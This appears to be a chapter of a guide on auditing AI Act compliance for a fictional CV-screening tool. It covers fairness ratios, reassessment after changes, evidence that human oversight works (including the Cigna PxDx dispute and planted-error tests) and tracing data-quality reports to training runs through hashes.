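"Positive" must mean bad credit in the printed figures, which are 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. The dataset classes 700 applicants as good credit risks and 300 as bad, which fits the class balance of 0.429 (300 divided by 700). The overall rate for any outcome must lie between the rates for women and men, and the bad-credit rate of 30% does, while the good-credit rate of 70% does not. The figures match exactly if 109 of 310 women and 191 of 690 men have bad credit, which adds up to the expected 300.

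Bad credit is hardly the outcome an applicant wants. If good credit is the favourable outcome, the rates are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men:

- Ratio of bad-credit rates: 27.68 / 35.16 = 0.787, which fails.
- Ratio of good-credit rates: 64.84 / 72.32 = 0.897, which passes.

The gap between women and men is 7.48 percentage points in both calculations, but it is proportionally larger when the rates are around 30% than when they are around 70%. Treating bad credit as the favourable outcome also makes men appear disadvantaged, because they have the lower rate, so a team that acted on the failure might try to help the wrong group.

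Neither calculation gives 0.818. The software may have calculated that figure from only part of the data, such as the training records, but Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their code and evidence files are public, so an auditor could rerun the test to check the reported figure. The good-credit calculation does support a pass on the full dataset. A later section covers how uncertain such ratios are when groups are small.

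The automatic check on the results file could not have found this problem because it confirms only that the file has the right structure. None of the 16 properties contains the favourable outcome. A company adopting this approach should add properties for that outcome, the groups and the exact portion of data behind each figure. These ratios describe the dataset's labels, not the trained model's decisions.

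### Changes that break a link

A test result stops being valid evidence about a product when the product changes in a way that could alter the result. In the table, the fictional CV tool uses a language model from another company.

| Change | What the old results may no longer show | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy and differences between groups | All tests of the tool's recommendations |
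| Prompt, the written instructions given to the model | How the tool interprets a CV, even with the same model | A fixed set of CVs under the old and new prompts |
| Retrieval index, the searchable documents the model draws on | Whether recommendations rest on the right job requirements | Fixed questions with known answers |
| Threshold, the score below which the tool recommends rejection | Impact ratios and the number of rejections to review | Both, including whether recruiters have enough time |
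| Upstream model, supplied by another company | Potentially all of the above | The full set of tests, plus a check of the supplier's new documents |

To notice these changes, the company needs version control for everything that affects the tool's output. A system such as Git can record who changed the code, prompts, thresholds and policies, and when. Models, datasets and indexes are often too large for this, so the company can store them elsewhere and keep their hashes in Git. For each release, it should save a list of all these versions. It should also keep old test results when it adds new ones, since overwriting a result destroys the evidence for the earlier release.

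Small settings belong on the list too. In a chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined, the operators did not log the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Two identical questions could get contradictory advice, with no record to explain why. The operators kept their prompts under version control, but none of the three edits made in eight weeks led to a compliance review. Even with version control, someone has to decide which changes require a test.

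A link can also break without any change to the company's own product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. If the supplier of the first system recalibrates its scores, the alarm system may perform worse even though it has not changed. The alarm system's provider should therefore test the format and range of incoming scores.

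### When a change is a substantial modification

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new, so the provider must repeat the assessment. Schnurr explains that the definition in Article 3(23) is about the effect of a change, so a change can still be a substantial modification if it leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) untouched. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses wider wording than the definition, covering changes that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

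Schnurr gives the example of a CV-screening system much like the fictional one. An employer buys it to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the employer the provider of the modified system.

Other cases are harder to decide: using the system for all job roles, retraining it on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off score, or replacing the upstream model. The answer depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. Schnurr published this analysis in June 2026 for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines at the time.

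A provider can plan for routine changes. The exception for changes determined in advance applies to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider described the changes under point 2(f) of Annex IV. This rule comes from the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet include the 2026 amendments. The general definition also excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. For the CV tool, a useful plan might allow monthly retraining on the same kind of applications, as long as accuracy and impact ratios stay within stated limits. If the plan contained only the sentence "we may update the model", an assessor would have nothing to compare with a later release.

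The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guidance on product rules, says that when a new assessment is necessary, the provider can reuse existing tests and documents for aspects the modification does not affect. With a well-kept chain, the provider can trace the changed item to the tests that depend on it and explain why the others still apply.

### The index rebuild that nobody reassessed

Paul and Nandy gave an example of a missed change at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. A company assesses a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness, then rebuilds the chatbot's retrieval index three weeks later. The rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody reassesses the system because the model's weights have not changed.

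These figures are illustrative. In the same work, Paul and Nandy also report a measured case, a chatbot for regulated advice that draws on 84,000 documents. Its rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks and three index rebuilds. An auditor might ask how they calculated the second figure, since 7.1% of 500 is 35.5 questions. They may have averaged several runs or used a different total. Even so, the case supports the point that a large rise in errors can follow an index rebuild while the model stays the same.

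The legal part of the example is less convincing. Paul and Nandy argue that the rebuild is not a substantial modification partly because the weights did not change, but the definition has no such test. If the provider had not planned for the rebuild and errors more than doubled, there would be a good case that the rebuild affected compliance with the accuracy requirement. The company's mistake was deciding, without measuring the effect, that no reassessment was needed. Even if the rebuild was not a substantial modification, the Act's duties on risk management and accuracy continue throughout the system's life.

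### Rerunning tests on each release

Paul and Nandy's remedy is a set of 43 automated criteria checked before release, at release and during use. Their software compares the current document collection's fingerprint with the one from the last assessment, and any difference triggers a review. This catches every rebuild, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, so the response needs to vary. In their scheme, minor signals lead to an automatic robustness test within four hours, more serious ones also require a manual risk review within 48 hours, and newly detected capabilities require a full reassessment.

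They also propose a rule for the minimum test score:

required score = the higher of (minimum for the field) and (documented score − permitted drop)

Suppose a provider's technical documentation states a score of 95%, the permitted drop is two points and the minimum for the field is 90%. Every release must then score at least 93%, because the drop is measured from the documented score. If it were measured from the previous release, five releases in a row could each lose one point and pass, taking the score down to the 90% minimum.

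Running the full set before release added about 45 minutes to the chatbot's release process. That is short enough to run everything each time, especially after a prompt change, whose effects are hard to predict. In a comparison on the chatbot, people using the software reproduced all eight findings of a manual audit in 18 hours instead of 72. They spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures. The evaluation covered only two systems and was run by its own designers, so other companies may not save as much time.

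For the CV tool, the release software could block any version that lacks a passing result for its exact combination of model, prompt, index and threshold. For tests with people, the provider should decide in advance which changes require a new trial and how long an old one remains valid, because it can't ask recruiters to repeat a two-day trial after every prompt edit.

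## Showing that human oversight works as described

Whether a recruiter reviews every rejection depends on the provider's software and on the people the employer chooses, trains and pays. Article 14 of the AI Act covers the software, which must allow the people overseeing it to understand the system, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system in a particular case, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

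Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to use the override button arguably lacks authority, and one who has twenty seconds for each CV arguably lacks support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

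### The draft standard on human oversight

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on this subject, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards institute DIN, gives the headings but not the requirements. A provider can use the list to see which subjects to prepare for, but can't claim to follow the draft based on the list alone. The right-hand column below is a practical reading for the fictional CV tool.

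| Heading in the draft | Question for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Can a recruiter judge a CV without using the recommendation? |
| Override | Can a recruiter turn a rejection into an invitation, and does the change last? |
| Reverse | What can a recruiter do once the rejection email has gone? |
| Safe state transition | If someone stops the tool, do the waiting rejections stay unsent? |
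| Reaction timeframe | How long does a recruiter have before the tool acts? |
| Overload and conflict | How many CVs can one recruiter review in a day, and who decides when two disagree? |
| Testing for automation bias | Do recruiters accept recommendations that are wrong? |
| Training material | Do the materials explain this tool's typical mistakes? |

The draft heading "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" matches almost exactly what the CV tool's hold does for rejections, but it is in a part about remote biometric identification, for which Article 14 already requires two people to verify a match separately. A hiring-tool provider therefore can't conclude from it that the final standard will require a hold, or that leaving one out would be safe.

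The draft has a part on measures that deployers carry out, including limits on the risk that may remain. But according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft's scope, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer looking for staffing advice may find it less useful than a provider would.

### Five kinds of record

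| Record | Example for the CV tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interface functions and permissions | Settings from the employer's installation: the hold is on, and recruiters can override without a manager | Whether the functions work |
| Function tests | A tester overrides a rejection in the released version and confirms that no rejection email leaves | Whether recruiters use the function |
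| Review and override records | Reviewer, opening time, decision time, recommendation, final decision and reason | Whether the recruiter thought about the CV |
| Staff-training and competence records | Course version, assessment result and the date the recruiter got access | Whether the skill survives a busy day |
| Error-catching tests | Results from wrong rejections that a tester planted among the real ones | Whether reviewers catch other kinds of error |

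The provider can supply the function tests before it sells anything. Most of the rest has to come from the employer.

A useful function test follows a decision through to its final effect. The tester should log in as an ordinary recruiter, because an administrator's account may have permissions that recruiters lack. After overriding a rejection, the tester should check the mail log, then check the application again the next morning in case an overnight update has restored the tool's recommendation. To test the stop function, the tester could stop the tool with 200 rejections waiting and count how many are still sent. Reversal is harder because a recruiter can't take back a sent email. The provider would have to define reversal as something a recruiter can still do, such as reopening the application and writing to the applicant. Even that is of little use if the employer has already filled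 the job.

Permissions and tests reveal little about reviewers' workload, which has to be calculated separately. If the tool recommends 600 rejections a day and two recruiters each have three hours for reviews, they have 36 seconds per application. The employer could still claim that recruiters open every application, but a claim that they assess each one would be hard to believe.

### Training and competence

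The 2026 amendment weakened the AI-literacy duty in Article 4. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the article used to require measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" and now requires only measures to support it. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

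Article 4 covers all staff who work with AI. Article 26(2) imposes a separate and stricter duty concerning the people who oversee a high-risk system.

Evidence of the recruiters' competence would include the training materials for the release in use, a test using CVs that the tool had judged wrongly, the pass mark, each recruiter's result, and a setting that withholds review permission until the recruiter passes. The auditor can compare the dates in the training list with those in the review log. If a temporary recruiter reviewed 60 applications in early October and took the course on 20 October, the claim "trained recruiters review every rejection" is false for those 60, even though the year-end training list looks complete.

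An auditor could also use records to check whether recruiters have the authority to override the system, by asking for every override that a manager later undid and for the recruiters' productivity targets. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe how the American health insurer Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent deciding on payment. One of them, Debby Day, said she was finding errors such as the wrong name or body part in patients' files, and that her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. If her account is right, she was competent to catch errors but was under pressure to spend less time looking for them.

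### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna also provides the best-known case of review records casting doubt on a promise of human review. After treatment, Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and procedures. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, to approve the denial.

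In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. The company also sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each had handled.

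Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing with statements from both sides, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says the doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's position that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna also says on its website that it automatically pays 94% of claims that go through PxDx and uses the process for only about 50 low-cost procedures.

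An auditor could make progress without settling the 1.2-second figure. According to the spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had an average of 9.5 seconds for each. If the auditor confirmed that the spreadsheet counts denials, as former Cigna doctors said it does, the volume alone would rule out more than a brief look at the average claim.

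A glance may be enough to see that two codes don't match, but whether that satisfies the promise depends on the promise's wording. Patients who sued Cigna in California allege that their insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court held that reading this wording to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

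The court was ruling only on whether the case could continue, a stage at which it assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It hasn't found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims. The court dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms entitling them to payment, but it let three of the six plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August records that one of the three left the case by agreement. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October for the patients' request to represent a wider class. The trial date was 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

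PxDx was probably not AI. The EU's definition requires an AI system to infer how to generate its output, and a list of permitted pairs written by people doesn't do that. Cigna describes PxDx as code matching that involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning, and its formal answer to the lawsuit again denies that it is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). However, software that follows fixed steps to compare codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The case is still relevant to the CV tool because the weak point was the human review, which would be just as weak if a machine-learning model produced the output.

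For the CV tool, the review log should record when a recruiter opened an application and when they made the decision. Very short intervals can contradict a claim of careful review. Long intervals don't prove it, because the recruiter may have left the page open while doing something else. A click on "confirm" adds little evidence, and less than an approval that another system records independently.

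### Why a 3% override rate is hard to read

Suppose that recruiters override 3% of the rejections the fictional tool recommends. The provider might present this as proof that the tool is accurate, and a critic might present it as proof that recruiters approve whatever they see. Both could be right, because the rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = (share of wrong recommendations × share of those that reviewers catch) + (share of correct recommendations × share of those that reviewers override by mistake)

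The table gives three invented situations, each with 1,000 recommended rejections.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Correct ones overridden | Total overrides | Wrong rejections sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 150 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Reviewers override at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 30 | 97 |

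Even a complete override log can't distinguish between these situations. Breaking the override rate down by recruiter and by queue length helps a little. If one recruiter overrides 9% and another with similar applications overrides none, somebody should find out why. A rate that falls whenever the queue grows would suggest that workload is the problem. Written reasons can also show whether recruiters override because of something in the CV or because of a hunch. But to learn how many errors recruiters miss, the employer needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

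### Forty planted errors

The employer prepares 40 applications from people who clearly meet the job's requirements, marks each one "reject", and places them among the real recommendations. Recruiters catch 14 of the 40, or 35%.

With only 40 cases, luck could have moved that figure a good deal. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

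(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.35 and n = 40, this gives a range of roughly 22% to 50%. A claim that recruiters catch at least 80% of wrong rejections would clearly fail, but a claim that they catch 40% would remain undecided because the range extends to both sides of that figure. The employer would need around 90 planted cases to narrow the range to about ten points either way.

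The result counts against both simple explanations of the 3% override rate. Recruiters caught 14 of the 40 errors, while random overrides at that rate would have caught only one or two, so they do notice some errors. But they missed 26 people who should have gone through.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how many errors recruiters miss at a 3% override rate. If recruiters catch real errors as often as planted ones and never override a correct rejection, 30 overrides in 1,000 imply about 86 wrong recommendations, 56 of which led to a rejection. The interval around the 35% catch rate gives a range of 60 to about 136 wrong recommendations.

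Those assumptions are shaky. Planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, since the tester has to be sure that they are errors. If so, recruiters probably miss more than 65% of real errors. Recruiters who suspect a test may also pay more attention than usual. The interval is also weak because it treats the 40 cases as independent. If four recruiters received ten each and caught nine, three, one and one, their catch rates would range from 10% to 90% around the 35% average, and the employer would know much less about its next recruiter than the interval implies.

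The test also does not explain the misses. The recruiters may have trusted the tool too much, had too little time, or not known what the job required. Giving the same applications to similar recruiters without any recommendation would help separate these causes. If they accept 38 of the 40, the recommendation probably misled the first group. If they accept only 15, the employer has a problem with its recruiters or its job description that would exist without the tool.

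### Planting errors without harming applicants

The tester should never change the recommendation for a real applicant. In this example, doing so would have denied 26 suitable people a chance at a job to show that reviewers miss errors.

A safer test uses invented CVs, or old ones that the employer has a legal basis to reuse and has stripped of identifying details. The procedure could run as follows:

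1. Two experienced recruiters who won't take part judge each CV without seeing a recommendation. The tester keeps only those that both would accept.
2. The tester writes down the number of cases, the pass mark and what counts as a catch before the test begins.
3. An engineer blocks outgoing email for the test applications and checks the block with a dummy case.
4. The tester spreads the cases over several weeks, so that 40 excellent candidates don't all turn up on a Monday morning.
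5. Afterwards, the tester removes the cases from hiring statistics and keeps a list of their identifiers, so that no auditor mistakes them for real applicants.

Planted test cases can still harm real applicants indirectly by taking up reviewers' time or a place on a shortlist. The employer should allow extra time for the reviews and remove the test cases before anyone compares finalists.

The employer can tell recruiters that it runs tests with planted cases without saying when, and may have to consult staff representatives first. Reporting results for the group is better than punishing individuals. A recruiter who fears punishment for missing a planted case can protect herself by overriding the system far more often, which would raise the catch rate without improving her judgement. The tester should therefore also check how many correct rejections recruiters overturn during the test.

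A provider can run a similar trial before sale with recruiters it hires. That would be reasonable evidence that the interface makes good review possible, but it wouldn't show whether recruiters would review as well at an employer with twice the workload.

### What experiments have found

The planted-error test above is invented, but researchers have run comparable experiments on discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the largest of those covered here. The researchers collected data on the effort and trustworthiness of 500 people in a laboratory and used it to train two recommendation systems, one optimised for accuracy and the other for fairness by gender and nationality. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany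 chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from one of the systems or without any.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system, which was optimised for accuracy, as readily as the fair one. It favoured men and Germans, and it moved the professionals' choices against women and Italians. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but they sometimes overrode its advice to suit their own preferences, so those preferences still affected the outcome. An override log would record those decisions as active human oversight.

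One likely reason is that reviewers see one case or a few at a time, while discrimination may show up only across many cases. A recruiter can notice that the CV tool has missed somebody's nursing degree, but she can't tell from a single application that it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A planted-error test can miss this problem too, unless the tester includes pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity.

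The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary hiring because participants, though they found the set-up relevant to their work, had reservations about the candidate characteristics, the weights attached to them and the format of the recommendations. In interviews they said they generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides and monitor both the AI's output and the final decisions for bias. For the CV tool, that means calculating impact ratios for both the recommendations and the recruiters' final decisions.

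*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a report in the human resources magazine HRD, describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar result. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five had equal qualifications, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The first round had no AI advice, and the others had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice, which the researchers simulated to control the amount of bias. Participants' choices tended to follow the bias in the advice. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias. An employer could record such a test as training, but this evidence suggests that most of the bias would remain.

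These experiments are about discrimination, and people may be better at catching plain factual mistakes. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that adding a human reviewer removes a tool's bias.

### Does an oversight promise make a bad tool look acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. It also argues that the policies cause harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the employee who approved the decision instead of the people who chose or built the tool.

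The CV tool shows how this could happen. A cautious employer might refuse to buy software if 86 of every 1,000 rejections it makes are wrong. The same employer might buy it if told that "a recruiter reviews every rejection", but 56 of those 86 people would still be rejected. If one of them sued, the recruiter's name would be in the log, even though the recruiter had only 36 seconds to decide.

Partial oversight is better than none if the employer would have used the tool anyway, since the recruiters did save the other 30. But if the employer bought the tool because of the promised review, the fair comparison is instead with whatever it did before, which may have been better or worse.

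Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it doesn't accept human oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Providers have separate duties on risk, data and accuracy, however well staffed the review team is. This answers Green as far as the legal text goes, but it is less convincing about purchasing, where a buyer may read one reassuring sentence and skip the accuracy figures.

The Cigna litigation suggests that a promise of human review can expose a company to legal challenge as well as protect it. The patients could challenge the process partly because, on their account, the plans promised a decision by a medical director. Without that promise, they would have had less basis for objecting to a computer sorting the claims. Such a challenge is possible only if someone can get the records, which in this case took leaked documents, a lawsuit and nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna.

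Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to examine their case and reject it. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers. A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch could supply part of the evidence. An employer could ask for the results before signing the contract, when a catch rate of 35% might still change its decision.

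## Tracing data-quality claims to the data a model was trained on

The recruiters who review the fictional CV tool's rejections are correcting a model that learned from old job applications. The company's second promise, "we check our data for quality", is about those applications. To test this promise, an auditor has to establish which data the company checked and whether the model learned from it.

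### What Article 10 asks for

Article 10 of the AI Act covers training data, which a model learns from; validation data, which developers use to choose settings and compare candidate models; and test data, which they use to measure the finished model. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, all three must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it, and as free of errors and gaps as possible. They must also take account of the setting where the provider intends people to use the system. For example, applications from Germany may not represent applicants in Spain well.

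The article also requires the provider's data management to address, among other things, design choices, the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and gaps. It must also address assumptions about what the data measure, which companies could easily overlook. If the CV tool's labels are past hiring decisions, the company is assuming that the people its customers hired were the suitable ones. An auditor can challenge that assumption once the company writes it down. Labels are also subject to the quality criteria, according to the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page. The rules on using sensitive personal data to look for bias, which the next section covers, have moved to Article 4a.

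Article 10 contains no numbers, so the provider has to choose measurements and pass marks. The table shows invented ones for the CV tool.

| Property | Measurement | Pass mark | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Share of applications for the kinds of job that customers fill with the tool | At least 95% | Jobs whose duties have changed since |
| Representativeness | A group's share of the dataset divided by its share of customers' applicants | At least 0.80 | Women who appear only in applications for junior roles |
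| Completeness | Share of required fields that contain a value | At least 98% | Applicants who are missing altogether |
| Correctness | Share of fields that match the original CV, in a random sample of 500 CVs | At least 99% | False statements on the CV itself |

Representativeness is the only one of these that needs a figure from outside the dataset. The company needs figures on who applies to its customers, which may be hard to get. Without them, "21% of our applications come from women" describes the data but can't count as a pass or a fail.

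### The standards on data quality

The international series ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning, but not every part helps with measurement. Part 2 provides a model of quality characteristics, which CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) relates to the AI Act. Part 3 covers data-quality management, but the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) excludes detailed processes, methods and metrics, so a company could follow Part 3 without measuring how representative its data are. Part 4 describes common ways of organising data-quality work, including the labelling of training data, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024).

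Part 3 is also a European standard, and DIN (2025) has published the German version. But Part 3 hasn't been cited in the Official Journal, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 10.

The draft standard prEN 18284 is intended for Article 10. VDE expects it to be the first choice for compliance, with ISO/IEC 5259 as operational guidance. The project began in September 2024, according to the page for DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project.

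According to its public abstract, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* provides metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but the abstract gives no formulas or thresholds. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a public set of slides by the convenor of the drafting group, outlines the standard's clauses. They cover dataset governance, raw data, annotations (labels), release, maintenance and retirement, and the use of datasets in AI. The last clause stresses the "semantic independence" of test data. The slides don't define the phrase, but test data would probably lack this independence if someone applied for a job twice with a slightly edited CV, and one version was in the training data and the other in the test data. The files would differ, but the test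 would partly measure what the model had memorized.

The outline dates from June 2025, when Davenport was still asking for more contributions on dataset governance and life cycle, so the final clauses may differ. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body. Drafts become easier to get once those bodies invite comments. The Greek body, ELOT, posted the text of the quality-management draft, *prEN 18286*, on its commenting site. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. A provider can arrange its records under the headings in the outline, but it can't yet claim to follow the standard.

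### From a job application to a model on sale

For the CV tool, the trail from the original data to the finished model could consist of nine records:

1. Source and licence: the contract under which each employer supplied its old applications, with the permitted uses and the end date.
2. Collection: the export date, the employers and vacancies, and the number of rows received.
3. Cleaning: the version of each script and the number of rows it removed, broken down by group.
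4. Labelling: the instructions, who labelled each CV, and how often two labellers agreed.
5. Quality report: the measurements, the pass marks and the exact dataset version.
6. Release: who approved that version for training, and when.
7. Data fingerprint: a hash of the released files.
8. Training-run record: the hash and row count of the data that the run used, the code version, the settings and the time.
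9. Model fingerprint: a hash of the weights that the run produced, for comparison with the model on sale.

People write most of the early records, but software can write the last three. The monitoring software of Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, from the credit-scoring test described earlier, runs seven checks alongside training. It hashes the data files and the model weights the run produces, traces which library functions the training script calls, and records the graphics processor and operating system.

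The labelling record needs more than a percentage. Suppose the company doesn't trust past hiring decisions and asks two recruiters to label the same 500 CVs as suitable or unsuitable. They agree on 430, or 86%. But each of them called 80% of the CVs unsuitable, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

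Chance agreement here is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.56. Agreement is weaker on the CVs that matter most to applicants, those that at least one recruiter called suitable. There were 135 of these, and both recruiters called only 65 of them suitable. A model trained on these labels would learn from many conflicting judgments about who deserves an interview. Higher agreement would be better, although two recruiters can also agree because they share a prejudice.

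### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, the function in Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' software, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in one CV produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If the hash in the quality report matches the hash in the training-run record, both records concern the same data.

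A matching hash shows that a dataset hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the data is of good quality. A dataset full of duplicates and wrong labels still has a valid hash, as does one that an attacker tampered with before release. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks on training data and pre-trained components, but a hash helps only against changes made after it was calculated.

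A mismatch can also be harmless, because sorting the same rows differently or saving them in another file format changes the hash. The company should use the same row order and format every time it hashes the data, or its staff will get used to explaining mismatches away. If an applicant exercises the right to have personal data erased, the company may no longer hold the old file, and nobody can recalculate its hash. The company then needs a dated record of the deletion to show why the file is gone.

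A hash also does not prove that the training run used the file. An engineer could have typed the hash into the run record. Even if software calculated it, the training script could have loaded a second file afterwards or dropped some rows in memory. In Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' design, the developer chooses which table to pass to the checking function, so a carelessly written script could check one table and train on another. It is safest to calculate the hash and count the rows after the last filter has run, immediately before training starts.

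### An accurate report about the wrong data

Suppose the fictional company shows an auditor a quality report on version 3 of its training dataset. The report lists 120,000 applications, 21% of them from women, and every figure is correct. But the training-run record for the model on sale lists version 4. Between the two versions, an engineer added a filter that removed 9,000 rows.

| | Version 3 | Removed | Version 4 |
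|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 120,000 | 9,000 | 111,000 |
| From women | 25,200 | 7,440 | 17,760 |
| Women's share | 21% | 83% | 16% |

The filter deleted about 30% of the women's applications and under 2% of everyone else's. Its purpose may have been innocent. Perhaps the engineer treated any CV with a work gap of more than a year as incomplete, and many of the women had taken parental leave. In that case, the filter raised the completeness score but made the data less representative.

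The loss can turn a pass into a fail, depending on the share of applicants who are women. If women make up 25% of the people who apply to the tool's customers, the representativeness ratio is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84 for version 3, above the pass mark of 0.80, and 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64 for version 4, below it.

An auditor who read only the quality report would find nothing wrong. Comparing the hash or row count in the report with the one in the run record would expose the problem in seconds. However, comparing file hashes would miss the problem if the engineer had put the filter inside the training script. The script would then load version 3, and both records would contain the same hash, although the model never saw 9,000 of the rows. Only a row count or hash taken after the filter would reveal this.

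The company's data procedure requires checks for duplicates, missing fields and wrong labels before training. If a complete archive contains no record of these checks for version 4, the records contradict the promise. Running the checks now would be useful, but it wouldn't meet the requirement to run them before training. Version 4 might well pass all three even if it is unrepresentative, because none of them covers who is in the data. The company needs to add a representativeness check to the procedure and run the procedure on the right file.

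Changing the version number on the old report would turn an accurate report into a false one. The company should measure version 4, decide whether the filter was justified and, if it wasn't, restore the rows and retrain. Only a test of outcomes by group can show whether the model treats women badly, because 17,760 applications could be enough to learn from. To prevent a repeat, the company could set the training software to start only if the hash of the data appears in an approved quality report.

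### When another company trained the model

The CV tool also uses a language model from another company, and the provider mostly can't trace that model's training data. It can't count the women in the data, look for wrong labels or find out which filters the supplier ran. If it accesses the model over the internet, it also can't hash the weights, so it has to rely on the version name and a fixed set of test questions to notice changes.

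It can still assemble evidence about the parts it controls or can observe:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data, with which the provider trained the model further | All four quality measurements, for those data | What the model had learned before |
| Retrieval sources, such as job descriptions | Whether they are correct and current | How the model interprets them |
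| Tests on recent applications from the intended population | How the whole tool performs on such applicants | Applicants and situations outside the test |
| The supplier's documents for companies that build on its model | The types and origin of the data, and how the supplier selected them | Whether the description is accurate |
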